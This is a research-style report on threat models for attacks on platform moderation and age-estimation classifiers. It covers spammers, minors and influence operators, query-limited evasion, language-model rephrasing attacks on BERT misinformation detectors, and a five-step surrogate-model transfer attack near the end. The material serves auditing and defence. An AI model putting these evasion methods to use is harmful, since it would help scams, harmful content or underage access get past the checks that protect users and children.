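# Threat models for attacks on content-moderation and demographic classifiers on user-generated platforms

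## What do these classifiers decide, and what does a threat model state?

User-generated platforms, such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, are online services where users supply most of the content. Staff cannot read all of it, so the companies rely on classifiers, which are machine-learning models that learn from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. A moderation classifier labels a post, image or account as allowed or in breach of the platform's rules. A demographic classifier estimates a personal trait, most often age but sometimes gender, ethnicity or location, from a face, writing or behaviour on the service. The operator is whoever runs the classifier and acts on its output, either the platform or a supplier.

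In computer security, a person who alters an input to make a classifier give the wrong answer is called an attacker. The term implies no judgement here and covers both a fraudster disguising a scam and someone hiding their home town from an advertiser. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can do and cannot do. Calling a classifier "robust" or "easily fooled" means little without one, since a filter that stops a bored teenager may not stop a business with a thousand accounts.

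### The path of a post

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) gives the best general description of the process. The British communications regulator based it on discussions with six companies, including Meta, Google, Reddit and Bumble. The account is simplified, and no single service follows it exactly.

When a user uploads an item, software first compares it with databases of material known to break the rules, and blocks publication if it finds a match. For images, the comparison typically uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint designed to stay similar when the picture changes slightly. Matching only catches copies of known material. Anything else usually goes live within seconds, and a classifier then scores it, though some services run the classifier before publication.

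The score comes with a degree of confidence, and the operator's thresholds determine what happens next. At Meta, the model only predicts, for example, that a post is hate speech. A separate enforcement system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human (Meta, 2022). Posts sent to a human wait in a queue, often while still visible, and operators order the queue by likely harm or audience size. User reports go into the same queue. If the moderator confirms a breach, the platform removes the post and may temporarily block the author from posting or close the account. The author can normally appeal, and some services also let users appeal when the platform rejects their reports.

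Ofcom points out that human moderators generally see only what a classifier has flagged or a user has reported. An attacker who keeps a post below the classifier's threshold therefore avoids human review too, unless a reader reports it, and readers who went looking for the content have little reason to.

The number of human moderators is also shrinking. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, and 94.1% of those removals involved no human review. The company had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms, found that the vast majority were automatic.

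Meta is now handing some of its human reviewers' work to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased rollout in which a new system takes over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing process in tests. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reported that language models had already replaced half of human review requests, with a target of 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

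People disagree about whether this has improved moderation. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relayed complaints from Meta employees that the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly remove posts. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both could be true, since average performance can improve while performance in some languages gets worse. When a post is doubtful, an attacker may now face a second review by another model, which may miss the same things as the first.

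### What demographic classifiers are for

Platforms use demographic classifiers in three settings: at an age gate, in the background of an existing account, and in profiling.

An age gate is a check that a user must pass before opening an account or seeing adult material. One common method is facial age estimation. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software captures an image of the face, converts it into a numerical representation, and feeds that to a model trained on faces of known age, which returns an estimated age or range. It does not identify the person. Since no method gives an exact age, services add a margin by setting a "challenge age" above the required age. A site that must keep out under-18s commonly sets it at 25, which admits fewer children but also stops many 20-year-olds.

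That margin is much harder to apply at 13, the minimum age on many social apps, because a challenge age of 20 would shut out the teenagers the app is allowed to serve. One supplier, Yoti, reports an average error of 1.2 years for children aged 6 to 12. With average errors of one to two years, a 12-year-old could pass for 14, according to a 2026 government study that POST quotes.

Platforms can infer age from account activity without using a camera. YouTube runs a model that estimates whether a user is over or under 18, regardless of the birth date on the account, and applies its teenage protections to users classified as under 18. YouTube says the signals include what people search for, the categories of video they watch and how long the account has existed. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* describes a system that analyzes entire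 profiles for contextual clues, such as birthday celebrations, to find children under 13 and teenagers who claim to be adults. Fortune (2026) also lists likes, comments, friends and login times, along with visual cues in photos such as height and bone structure. Unlike an age gate, which checks a user once, a model of this kind can revise its estimate for as long as the account stays in use.

Profiling is the use that people are least likely to notice. A profiler infers personal traits from what people post, for example to choose which advertisements they see or to study how opinion differs between regions or age groups. An age classifier's output can determine whether profiling is used for advertising. Google stops personalising advertisements for anyone its systems judge may be under 18, and EU law has prohibited targeted advertising to minors on online platforms since 2024. Privacy papers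 often call the profiler "the attacker" because it intrudes on users' privacy. In a threat model for the classifier, the attacker is instead the user who edits a post so that the profiler guesses wrong.

### Goal, knowledge, abilities, constraints

A usable threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and constraints. The goal is the wrong answer the attacker wants from the classifier and what they hope to gain from it. Knowledge is what they can find out about the classifier, from its full internals to only its yes-or-no answers. Abilities are what they can change and how often they can try. Constraints are limits such as money, time and the need to keep the content usable.

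*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a threat model for text. The attacker has ordinary user accounts, knows nothing about the moderation system's design, training data or decision rules, and sees only its verdicts and sometimes a confidence score. The attacker can change the content of a post but cannot influence the platform's policies. The goal is to get the post past the system while human readers can still recognise what it says.

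The same four headings fit very different people. Take a spammer who sells counterfeit shoes, and a 12-year-old who wants an Instagram account.

| | Spammer | 12-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put a shop's link in front of as many readers as possible | Pass as 13 or older |
| Knowledge | Which posts stay up and which disappear | That a check exists, and whether it let them in |
| Abilities | Many accounts; can edit text and pictures and try again after each removal | Can give a false birth date or alter what the check receives |
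| Constraints | Readers must still understand the offer and reach the shop; every lost account costs money | One face, little money, few attempts; the account must stay usable among friends |

Constraints are the easiest part of a threat model to leave out, but they often determine the outcome. The spammer's text and link are the payload, which must still reach the human audience after the alteration. A spammer who scrambles the offer until no filter can read it also loses the customers. The 12-year-old must keep the account after getting through the gate, but normal use keeps supplying the activity that an age model uses.

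The spammer and the 12-year-old can also tolerate different rates of failure. A spammer can lose 99 posts out of 100 and still make a profit if posting is cheap enough. The 12-year-old needs to succeed only once, but that success has to last. The spammer also faces almost entirely automated moderation. In figures for late 2022 that Ofcom cites, fully automated tools carried out 99% of Pinterest's removals for spam, compared with 3% of its removals for self-harm and harmful behaviour.

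### Kinds of attack and kinds of error

The spammer and the 12-year-old are both attempting evasion, in which the attacker changes the input at the time of use and leaves the model as it is. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns. Systems such as Meta's learn from the decisions of human reviewers, so anyone able to skew enough of those decisions could in principle skew the model. In model theft, the attacker sends a classifier many inputs and uses the outputs to build a copy. The copy is valuable in itself, and the attacker can also use it as a surrogate for testing evasion attempts.

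A classifier can miss a violation (a false negative) or flag innocent content (a false positive). Most evasion attacks aim to cause false negatives, but an attacker may also want a false positive, for instance to get a rival's post removed.

Operators cannot simply reduce both errors at once. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a near-identical picture in which two changed words make the headline true. If the matching is too loose, the accurate version is removed along with the false one, and if it is too strict, the screenshot stays up.

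Published accuracy figures usually measure only one of these errors. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU were correct in the second half of 2025. It removed about 112 million items in that period, 93.8% of them without human review. If the same accuracy rate holds for these automated removals, roughly 2.5 million of them were wrong. The 97.6% figure does not cover violations that the system missed.

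Appeals provide evidence of both kinds of error, but the sample is skewed because people mostly appeal when they think they will win. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Courthouse News reported that an independent dispute centre set up under the same law reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to take down reported hate speech and overturned 70%. Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, and neither separates the classifier's ordinary mistakes from those someone deliberately caused, which a measure of attacks has to do.

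### The attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, who tested three commercial image-moderation services, define it in a form that amounts to this:

**Attack success rate = (inputs flagged before the change but passed after it) ÷ (inputs flagged before the change)**

The denominator of the attack success rate excludes everything that the classifier would have let through without an attack. Suppose a tester has 1,000 pictures that break the rules, and the classifier flags 900 of them. The tester alters every picture, and 90 of the 900 now pass. The attack success rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%. A tester who counted every altered picture that passed would also include the 100 that the classifier had already missed, assuming they still pass, and would report 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. More than half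 of those 190 pictures had passed before they were altered. Similarly, if age-check software takes an undisguised 12-year-old for 14, that error does not count as a successful attack.

Some studies include in the denominator only inputs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, which requires reliable ground-truth labels. Alecci and colleagues instead take each service's first verdict as the baseline, because the labels in public datasets can be wrong and the services have different rules. A minor drawback is that if a service wrongly flags a harmless picture and then passes an altered version, this counts as a successful attack even though the second verdict was correct.

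The rate also means little unless the payload survives, since any image filter will pass a picture blurred beyond recognition. To account for this, Alecci and colleagues compared the adjustable alterations only at set levels of structural similarity to the original, and Yang and colleagues asked human readers whether they could still recognise the harmful message.

Even a carefully measured attack success rate does not show how much more harmful content a platform will carry. Suppose 1,000,000 people each submit one post, and 1% of the posts (10,000) break the rules. The classifier catches 90% of those and misses 1,000. If a fifth of the 9,000 people it caught alter their post and try again, and half of these 1,800 succeed, another 900 posts get through. The total missed rises to 1,900, and the share caught falls from 90% to 81%.

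In general, if *V* posts break the rules, the classifier catches a share *c* of them, a share *a* of the people caught adapt, and a share *s* of those succeed, then:

**Missed posts = V × [(1 − c) + c × a × s]**

The share who adapt (*a*) and the share who succeed (*s*) affect the total missed only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. If all 9,000 had adapted, the same mediocre trick would have raised the total missed to 5,500. A perfect trick used by only 2% of them would have raised it to 1,180. Laboratory tests usually alter every input, which sets *a* at 100%, so they measure only *s*. Estimating *a* requires studying what real users do after a platform removes their posts.

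The calculation also assumes one retry each, which is more realistic for the 12-year-old than for the spammer. If a persistent poster makes three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, they get through 87.5% of the time, and the total missed in the original example rises from 1,900 to 2,575.

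## Who attacks these classifiers, and what do they gain?

What people stand to gain mostly determines how many try again after a platform removes their posts, and how hard they try. The table below sorts attackers by motive. Its budget and tolerance entries are rough judgements, and the rows overlap. For example, a scammer may buy accounts from a reseller, and a teenager may buy a bypass.

| Attacker | Goal | Budget | Tolerance for failure |
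|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of spam, scams, gambling and pornography | Customers | Whatever sales will cover | Very high if posts and accounts are cheap |
| Harassers | To hurt or silence someone | Mostly spare time | High; one message that arrives can be enough |
| Influence operators | To shift opinion or satisfy a client | From about $100 in ads to a permanent staff | Very high while someone pays |
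| Creators who think a filter wrongly suppresses them | To keep an audience and income | Time | Low; a penalty may cost them the account |
| Minors | Access to a service or to adult material | Little money | High per attempt; one success is enough |
| Adults who refuse to hand over identity data | Lawful access without a record | Moderate | Moderate; they can try another site |
| Resellers of bypasses and verified accounts | Fees | Skilled labour and automation | Low once customers have paid |
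| People avoiding profiling | To keep a trait private | Little | Low; one revealing post can undo the rest |
| Rivals who want others' content removed | Less competition, or a silenced opponent | Enough accounts to file complaints | High; a rejected complaint costs little |
| Auditors | To measure errors | Research funds, within legal and ethical limits | Complete; a failed attack is also a result |

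### How the pornography trade worked in 2018

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest account of sellers at work. It describes an underground advertising business on two Chinese platforms, the discussion forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. Both banned pornography, so advertisers posted explicit pictures with contact details on them, distorted with noise, blur or stickers to get past filters.

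Such pictures did not last long on Tieba, so from March to July 2018 the researchers' software repeatedly checked the 150 newest posts in each of the 63 most active forums to copy pictures before anyone deleted them. On Weibo, advertisers preferred the comments under popular accounts, so the software collected pictures from comments on 76,763 accounts with more than 10,000 followers. Together the two searches produced about 4.04 million pictures.

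Yuan and colleagues found the advertisements by looking for two things they must contain, a way to buy and enough of a visible body to interest viewers. The software discarded pictures without text or a QR code (a square barcode that a phone can read), located each person in the rest, and checked only that part of the picture for explicit content. It then kept only pictures that at least one of four widely used detectors had missed, which left 4,353, or about one picture in 930. The collection therefore excludes attempts that all four detectors caught, so it cannot be used to measure how often the advertisers failed.

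Most of the pictures advertised sexual products, including videos, comics and apps for live sex shows. Others advertised gambling sites, drugs or virtual goods for video games. The advertisers earned nothing until a viewer left the platform. Of the 3,432 contact details in the pictures, 1,430 were QR codes, which viewers could scan with the messaging app WeChat without typing anything. Most of the rest were account names on messaging services.

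The largest campaign ran for three months on Tieba and used 1,314 accounts to spread 1,325 pictures, 1,238 of them variants of a single image. Its QR codes led to 19 web addresses. Some passed through Sina's link shortener and a Sohu redirect page, both run by large Chinese internet companies, before reaching less reputable domains. The links led to at least seven sexual apps. Most were dead by the time the researchers followed them, but one still led to a sexual live-streaming app, and the campaign's pictures were screenshots from it.

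That suggests the app's operators, or promoters working for them, profited. Yuan and colleagues don't report how much they earned or how they divided it. Some advertisers took other people's altered pictures and erased the original contact details, so there was apparently enough money involved to make the pictures worth stealing.

Accounts were a running cost for advertisers, who created some and hijacked others from ordinary users. The paper reports 1,676 hijacked accounts in its introduction but only 166 on Tieba and 211 on Weibo in its detailed analysis. The smaller total, 377, is safer to rely on. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted these pictures, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

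The researchers also examined 80,000 pictures from popular tweets and found only six of the same kind. They attributed the difference to stricter censorship in China, which gave advertisers more reason to disguise what they posted.

### The same trade since then

*Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 12.4 million posts advertising illicit goods and services, found by searching the platform between November 2022 and April 2023. Of these, 70% advertised pornography or sexual services and 13% advertised gambling. Sellers moved customers off Twitter, usually to messaging apps or their own websites.

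More than 90% of the posts the researchers sampled were still up after two months, but only about 21% of the oldest were still up after six. The first figure probably overstates the sellers' success, because the researchers could sample only posts that had lasted long enough to be found. Twitter mostly removed posts by suspending the accounts behind them. In a check of about 154,000 accounts, suspended accounts averaged 87 illicit posts in the data, compared with three for those still active. Some of the active accounts may have been newer, but the gap suggests that a seller with many accounts lasts longer by posting little from each.

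*Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting this kind of advertising, still describes an arms race that moves between platforms and between text and images. Some of the best recent evidence concerns "nudify" services, which use AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nudes without their consent. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, tracked their advertising from August 2025 to March 2026 for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. On Facebook, advertisers used hints such as "spicy" and covered parts of their pictures with black boxes or emojis. On X, about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated or fake, openly used words like "nudify" to promote one service. They posted some 74,000 times in eleven months, an average of fewer than two posts per account.

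Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) adds that some of these advertisers use harmless pictures to evade nudity detection. Meta removed more than 344,000 ads for nudify apps between November 2025 and January 2026. In the 2018 trade, the explicit picture was the bait, so some of it had to stay visible. A nudify advertiser can use just a suggestive sentence and a link, which gives an image classifier much less to detect.

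Customers of these services buy tokens to generate pictures, and partners who send customers earn a commission. One service claims that its partners have made $2.6 million, but Patane could not verify the figure. Demand is large, as 404 Media reported on a study in which 31 websites for such tools drew a combined 21 million visits a month. Because of the commissions, the person who disguises an ad may be a partner rather than the service's operator, in which case the service continues after a platform bans that person.

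Scams are an even bigger business. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 134 million scam ads that year, up to early December. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* describes advertisers who get a harmless ad approved, for running shoes for example, and then replace it with a politician's fake endorsement of a cryptocurrency scheme, so the scam itself does not have to pass the initial review. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, relays an estimate that ads for scams and banned goods brought Meta roughly $16 billion in revenue. Meta disputes parts of that account, but even a tenth of that sum would pay for a lot of trial and error.

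### Why a seller can fail nineteen times out of twenty

Suppose each post costs a seller 10 cents, including a share of the accounts lost, and each post that survives brings in $2. If *k* is the cost of an attempt, *r* the revenue from a surviving post and *p* the share of posts that survive, the seller makes money when:

**p × r > k**

The break-even survival rate is *k* ÷ *r*, here 5%. An operator that raises its catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the seller's revenue, but the business remains profitable. At 97.5%, the seller loses money unless accounts become cheaper. The operator can also try to raise *k*. Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, which should make disposable advertising accounts harder to obtain.

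A teenager at an age gate cares about something different, the chance that at least one attempt works. For *n* independent attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, that is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If *p* is 5%, which is enough for the seller to break even, about 14% of teenagers would get past the gate in three attempts. With 20 attempts, 64% would. Limiting attempts therefore helps a lot at a gate, but much less against someone with thousands of accounts.

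Real attempts by the same child are not independent, though. A 12-year-old whom the software estimates to be 16 will probably pass again, while one it estimates to be 11 will probably keep failing until they change method, perhaps by borrowing an adult's login.

### Who gets round age checks

Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, studied 154 adult websites in Italy, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They divide the people who get round age checks into three classes:

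- **The motivated underage user** wants to see adult material and tries cheap workarounds, such as a false declaration, a parent's login or a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.
- **The privacy-conscious adult** may legally enter but does not want a record that links their identity to pornography. This person uses many of the same workarounds and has more money to spend.
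- **The fraudulent identity provider** sells ways through the check, including verified accounts and forged identity material. The class also covers activists who distribute such tools for political reasons.

A teenager may get past a classifier once by luck, but a provider needs a method that works repeatedly for strangers, which it can then sell many times. Lavermicocca and colleagues judged some technical methods to be beyond most minors unless a provider packaged them, so providers also expand what teenagers can do.

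The researchers drew these classes from earlier literature and did not estimate how many people belong to each. Their case for the identity provider relies partly on analogy with impersonation markets and deepfake fraud elsewhere. There is more direct evidence of a trade in social media accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 dormant Facebook accounts that had been mass-produced, mainly in Pakistan. Meta thinks the plan was probably to let them age before scammers used them. A content classifier has nothing to examine in a dormant account, and one clue was a set of Hindi names that a native speaker would be unlikely to choose. Meta has also sent legal demands to eight former business partners over services that included renting out trusted accounts. Wang and colleagues found that 0.43% of the illicit posts on Twitter, or about 53,000, offered forged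 documents.

The study's threat model also includes criminals who steal identity data and insiders who misuse it. They don't need to fool a classifier, but they help explain why adults refuse to hand over the data. In 2025 a breach at a supplier to the chat service Discord exposed images of government identity documents.

A regulator could object that an age check only has to stop children who come across pornography by accident or make little effort to find it. Lavermicocca and colleagues reply that these systems ask every adult for sensitive data, and that if people can bypass them easily, the protection may not justify the loss of privacy. Their reply seems right for checks that demand a document or a face scan, but weaker for a check that collects almost nothing.

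### Do influence operators alter content?

An influence operation is a covert campaign to shift opinion, often for a government or a paying client. Posting propaganda is not in itself an attack on a moderation classifier, and much propaganda breaks no content rule. Meta removes the networks of accounts behind these campaigns because they use fake identities in a coordinated way, regardless of what they post. Evidence that the operators change their content to get past a filter is much more limited.

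The clearest case is Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for imitating news organisations. According to Meta, as reported by Tech Policy Press, the campaign's operators responded to a blocked ad by submitting new versions with an increasingly thick line through the text. They also tried different combinations of captions and pictures, some about politics and some about croissants, to see which would pass.

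DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) reports that at least 24 TikTok accounts posted hundreds of videos, often masking content to evade detection, and drew millions of views. Outside investigators can only infer why someone masked a video, but there is little doubt about the motive when someone alters a blocked ad and resubmits it.

Other operators avoid the relevant rule instead. Meta describes a network in France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients, that paid for patriotic ads without political content to attract followers. The network then put unpaid political posts in their feeds, which avoided the rules on political advertising. It spent about $21,400 on ads, and its Facebook pages had about 184,000 followers. A Russian network aimed mainly at France spent about $6,400 and had around 200 followers each on Facebook and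 Instagram.

The Doppelganger influence campaign gets poor results from its ads on Meta's platforms. Meta says its systems typically block the ads before anyone sees them, and DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024) describes one that stayed up for only a few hours. The campaign stopped for more than a month in early 2026, then returned in March with the same methods. A business that relied on sales from such ads would fail, but an influence operation can continue for as long as the client pays. A contractor may also find it easier to report how many ads it placed than how many people it persuaded.

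### Harassers and rivals

Unlike a scam, which has to make sense to thousands of strangers, a threat only has to make sense to its victim. A harasser can therefore use a private nickname or a photograph of the victim's street, which looks harmless to a classifier without the context. Some people also sell harassment as a service. About 22,000 of the illicit posts that Wang and colleagues found, or about 0.18%, offered services such as stalking or flooding a phone with calls.

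Meta has taken down more than 200 networks since 2017, according to its *Security* page. These include brigading networks, which gang up on people, and mass-reporting networks, which file complaints in bulk. The total also includes influence operations and espionage, so the number of each kind is unclear.

Mass reporting suits a rival who wants a false positive, because even a temporary removal can help if it is well timed. When a shop's competitor disappears during a holiday sale, the shop benefits immediately, even if the platform restores the competitor's page a week later.

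### Attackers with legitimate motives

Many people who alter their posts to evade filters have done nothing harmful. Creators who discuss suicide, for example, may write "unalive" because they expect a filter to suppress the ordinary word. Their suspicion is reasonable, since platforms reverse many decisions that users appeal. But creators rarely see what a classifier decided. A video may reach few people because few liked it, so its creator may be trying to evade a filter that never flagged it.

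Sellers of lawful adult content are a borderline case. Revealing Reality's *The OnlyFans funnel on social media* describes creators who keep their posts just within a platform's rules and send viewers to a landing page that links to a subscription site. The extra step may make it harder for the platform to recognise the account's purpose. A classifier that passes each post is correct, even if the account as a whole breaks the rules.

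Unlike spammers, people trying to avoid profiling usually get no feedback on whether they succeeded. They also have to be consistent, because a profiler can combine hundreds of posts, and one photograph taken outside a local school may reveal what the other posts hid.

Auditors attack classifiers to measure them, usually under restrictions that other attackers ignore. Lavermicocca and colleagues submitted only documents that were clearly fake, and Wang and colleagues stayed within Twitter's limits on automated searches. Even so, Tech Policy Press reports that platforms including Facebook often ban the dummy accounts researchers use to test what gets flagged. So a classifier that withstands an audit may still fail against a seller who can make many more attempts.

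The word "attacker" fits privacy-conscious adults least well. If a 40-year-old shows an age check somebody else's face and it returns "adult", the person has deceived the check, but the result is correct. A security test would count this as a successful bypass, although no child has gained access. The operator often cannot tell these adults from children who bypass the check. If most of the people bypassing it are adults, tightening it will mostly obstruct people who were entitled to enter, whereas if most are children, the check is failing at its main purpose.

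## What can an attacker see and control?

An attacker may know only vaguely that filters exist, or may know the rules and thresholds as an insider would. Between these extremes, an attacker may be able to see what happens to their own posts, query a commercial service that returns scores, test against a surrogate model, or run a downloaded copy of the platform's model. More access mainly helps the attacker fail less visibly, because they can do more of the search for a working attack in private.

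Attackers differ less in what they can control than in what they can see. Anyone who posts on a platform can change the text or picture, choose which account to post from, and try again. They cannot change the model, its thresholds or the queue for human review. At an age check, the user may also control the camera, and therefore what the software receives.

### General knowledge and trial and error

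A person with only general knowledge can still use changes that aren't tailored to any model, such as blur, noise, a sticker or a misspelling. Most teenagers, many creators and people avoiding profilers work this way.

An attacker can learn a classifier's verdict by posting something and watching what happens to it. Spammers and scammers have this access, as do influence operators whose ads the platform blocks. Each attempt is a query that usually returns only a yes or no. Researchers have automated this trial and error in "decision-based" attacks, in which a program alters a picture, checks the verdict, and searches for the smallest change that passes.

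The first such attack needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. Later ones cut that by a factor of between ten and a thousand. But the total is the wrong thing to count, they argue. Uploading holiday photographs costs a user almost nothing, whereas every upload that the platform flags brings the account closer to a ban. They write the cost as:

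**Cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)**

At the time of the study, Meta stopped an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photographs in a single album. The researchers guessed from these rules and similar ones at Twitter that a flagged query is a thousand to ten thousand times as damaging to an attacker as an unflagged one.

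In existing attacks, the classifier flagged at least half of the queries. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several of these attacks to search more among pictures that pass, and tried one on a commercial detector of nudity and sexual images. To reach the same typical level of distortion, the original attack needed 172 flagged queries per picture and the new version needed 79. At seven violations per account, an attacker would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the new one. The changes to the pictures were noticeable, but the content was still sexual.

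Twelve accounts are a large loss for one picture, but the loss matters less if the picture can then circulate widely. Variants of a single image circulated widely in the largest campaign of the 2018 Chinese pornography trade.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that attacks designed to avoid flags can need millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that unflagged queries cost money too. This is a serious problem for some of the redesigned attacks, which needed at least 350 times as many queries in total as the originals. It hardly affects the attack on the commercial detector, which needed 311 queries in total instead of 225.

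### How many accounts does one success cost?

If each attempt to post a disguised advertisement has a 5% chance of passing moderation, ten independent attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success.

If the operator closes an account after three failures, each account has about a 14% chance of producing a success, so the attacker needs about seven accounts, on average, to get one. If *p* is the chance that an attempt passes and *b* is the number of failures that triggers a ban:

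**Accounts per success = 1 ÷ [1 − (1 − p)ᵇ]**

The attacker needs an average of 20 accounts per success if the platform bans each account after its first failed attempt, but only 3.3 if it bans after the seventh. If accounts cost $1 each, the ban policy alone can change the cost of a success from $3.30 to $20, with the same classifier.

A ban after one failure would be hard on innocent users, though. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one innocent post in 1,000, and a user posts 300 times a year. That user would have a 26% chance of losing the account within a year. If the ban came after three flags instead, the chance would be about 0.4%.

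A spammer's attempts, like a child's at an age gate, are not independent, so the 40% is only a reference point. If 5% of disguises always pass and the rest never do, an attacker who tries the same disguise ten times succeeds only 5% of the time. An attacker who changes the disguise after each failure does better, and one who learns from the failures may beat 40%.

Operators also learn from failed posts. They may add a post's fingerprint to their database of known material, or use the post to find other accounts on the same phone, in which case the attacker can lose several accounts after one failure.

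### Services that return scores

Several companies sell moderation as a cloud service. A customer sends a picture and receives a verdict, often with a score. Anyone who can open an account has this access, and the supplier expects to receive prohibited pictures, so sending one does not count as a violation. A score is more informative than a verdict because an attacker who changes a picture and sees its score drop from 95 to 88 knows that the change helped, even though the picture would still fail. This access is most useful against a platform that buys the same service.

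Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, ran an early test of cloud image detectors from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft. They collected 300 pictures, 100 each of pornography, violence and politicians. For each service, they used only the pictures that it flagged before any alteration. This excluded the 46 pornographic pictures that Microsoft's detector missed and the 70 violent ones that Google's missed.

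One attack used the score to guide its changes, altering a few pixels at a time in the part of the picture that mattered most. It succeeded on 19% of the pornographic pictures at Alibaba and on every violent picture at Baidu, where it needed about 200 queries and changed 38 pixels on average. At Baidu's price at the time, 200 queries cost about three cents, but the researchers paid nothing because they stayed within the free quotas.

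Hiding the score did not make Google's detector secure. Google returned only words such as "likely" or "very unlikely", so Li and colleagues could not run the score-based attack there. But an attack that needed only the verdict still succeeded on 78% of the pornographic pictures and 75% of the violent ones. This attack usually left more visible damage than the score-based one.

The study's best-known result, a success rate of around 100% for ordinary image processing, is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers strengthened some treatments until the picture passed. Another treatment reduced pictures to pure black and white, which left politicians recognisable but obscured much of the pornographic content. The figures also describe the services as they were in 2019.

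### What can an attacker do in 50 attempts?

Attacks on text classifiers have sometimes needed several thousand queries for a single text, far more than a platform would allow. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) sets a limit of 50 queries, because estimates of how many posts social media companies allow per user per day range from 10 to 100.

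The TREPAT system asks a language model to rephrase parts of a text. It splits the rephrasings into small changes and tries combinations of them, keeping the five versions of the text that lower the classifier's score most. It stops when the classifier's decision changes or it reaches its query limit. A simpler variant of the system submits each rephrasing whole.

The researchers tested both on four tasks and four types of classifier. The table shows the share of texts whose classification changed when the target was BERT, an older and fairly small language model. It compares both with an earlier attack that replaces single words.

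| Text | Average length | Word replacement | TREPAT | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with propaganda | 24 words | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Twitter threads with rumours | 320 words | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Partisan news articles | 709 words | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

The word-replacement attack first removes words one at a time to find which ones matter, so a long article uses up the budget before the attack has achieved anything. Larger classifiers were not necessarily harder to fool than BERT.

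Whole rephrasings fooled the classifier more often but changed the original wording more, and on the propaganda sentences they also scored much lower for preserving the meaning. Two linguists compared a sample of TREPAT's successful attacks with those of rival methods. Where they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. Because this only compares TREPAT with its rivals, it doesn't establish that readers would still take away the original claim.

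The best attack also depended on how many queries the attacker could make. TREPAT did best at limits of 10 to 100 queries, but an older method designed for unlimited queries did better at 250. An attack that does best in a test with no query limit can therefore be a poor choice on a real platform.

Przybyła and colleagues gave the attacker one unrealistic advantage by letting TREPAT read a continuous score, such as "27% credible", when a user would normally see only whether the post stayed up. They did this so that platforms could use the tool for testing but attackers could not easily use it on a platform.

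The simulated attacker also never lost an account. On the propaganda sentences, TREPAT averaged about 28 queries per text and succeeded on 38.7% of texts, or 72 queries per success. If every failed query counted as a violation and three violations closed an account, each success would use up about 24 accounts, or about 79 for news articles. Few posts are worth losing that many accounts, so attackers have good reason to prefer tricks that need only two or three attempts, such as typographic ones, or to search for a successful text off the platform.

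### Transfer from a surrogate model

A surrogate model gives the attacker somewhere to search. An attack by transfer goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker collects labelled examples of allowed and prohibited content, usually from public sources.
2. The attacker trains a model on them, or downloads one that does a similar job.
3. Because the attacker can inspect this model's internals, a program can calculate which small changes to a picture would most reduce its "prohibited" score.
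4. The attacker checks that the altered picture passes the surrogate and that people can still see the payload.
5. The attacker posts the picture on the platform, which may take only one attempt.

An attack built on one model can transfer to another because models trained for the same task often rely on similar patterns. But the attacker cannot know in advance whether the two models are similar enough for the attack to work.

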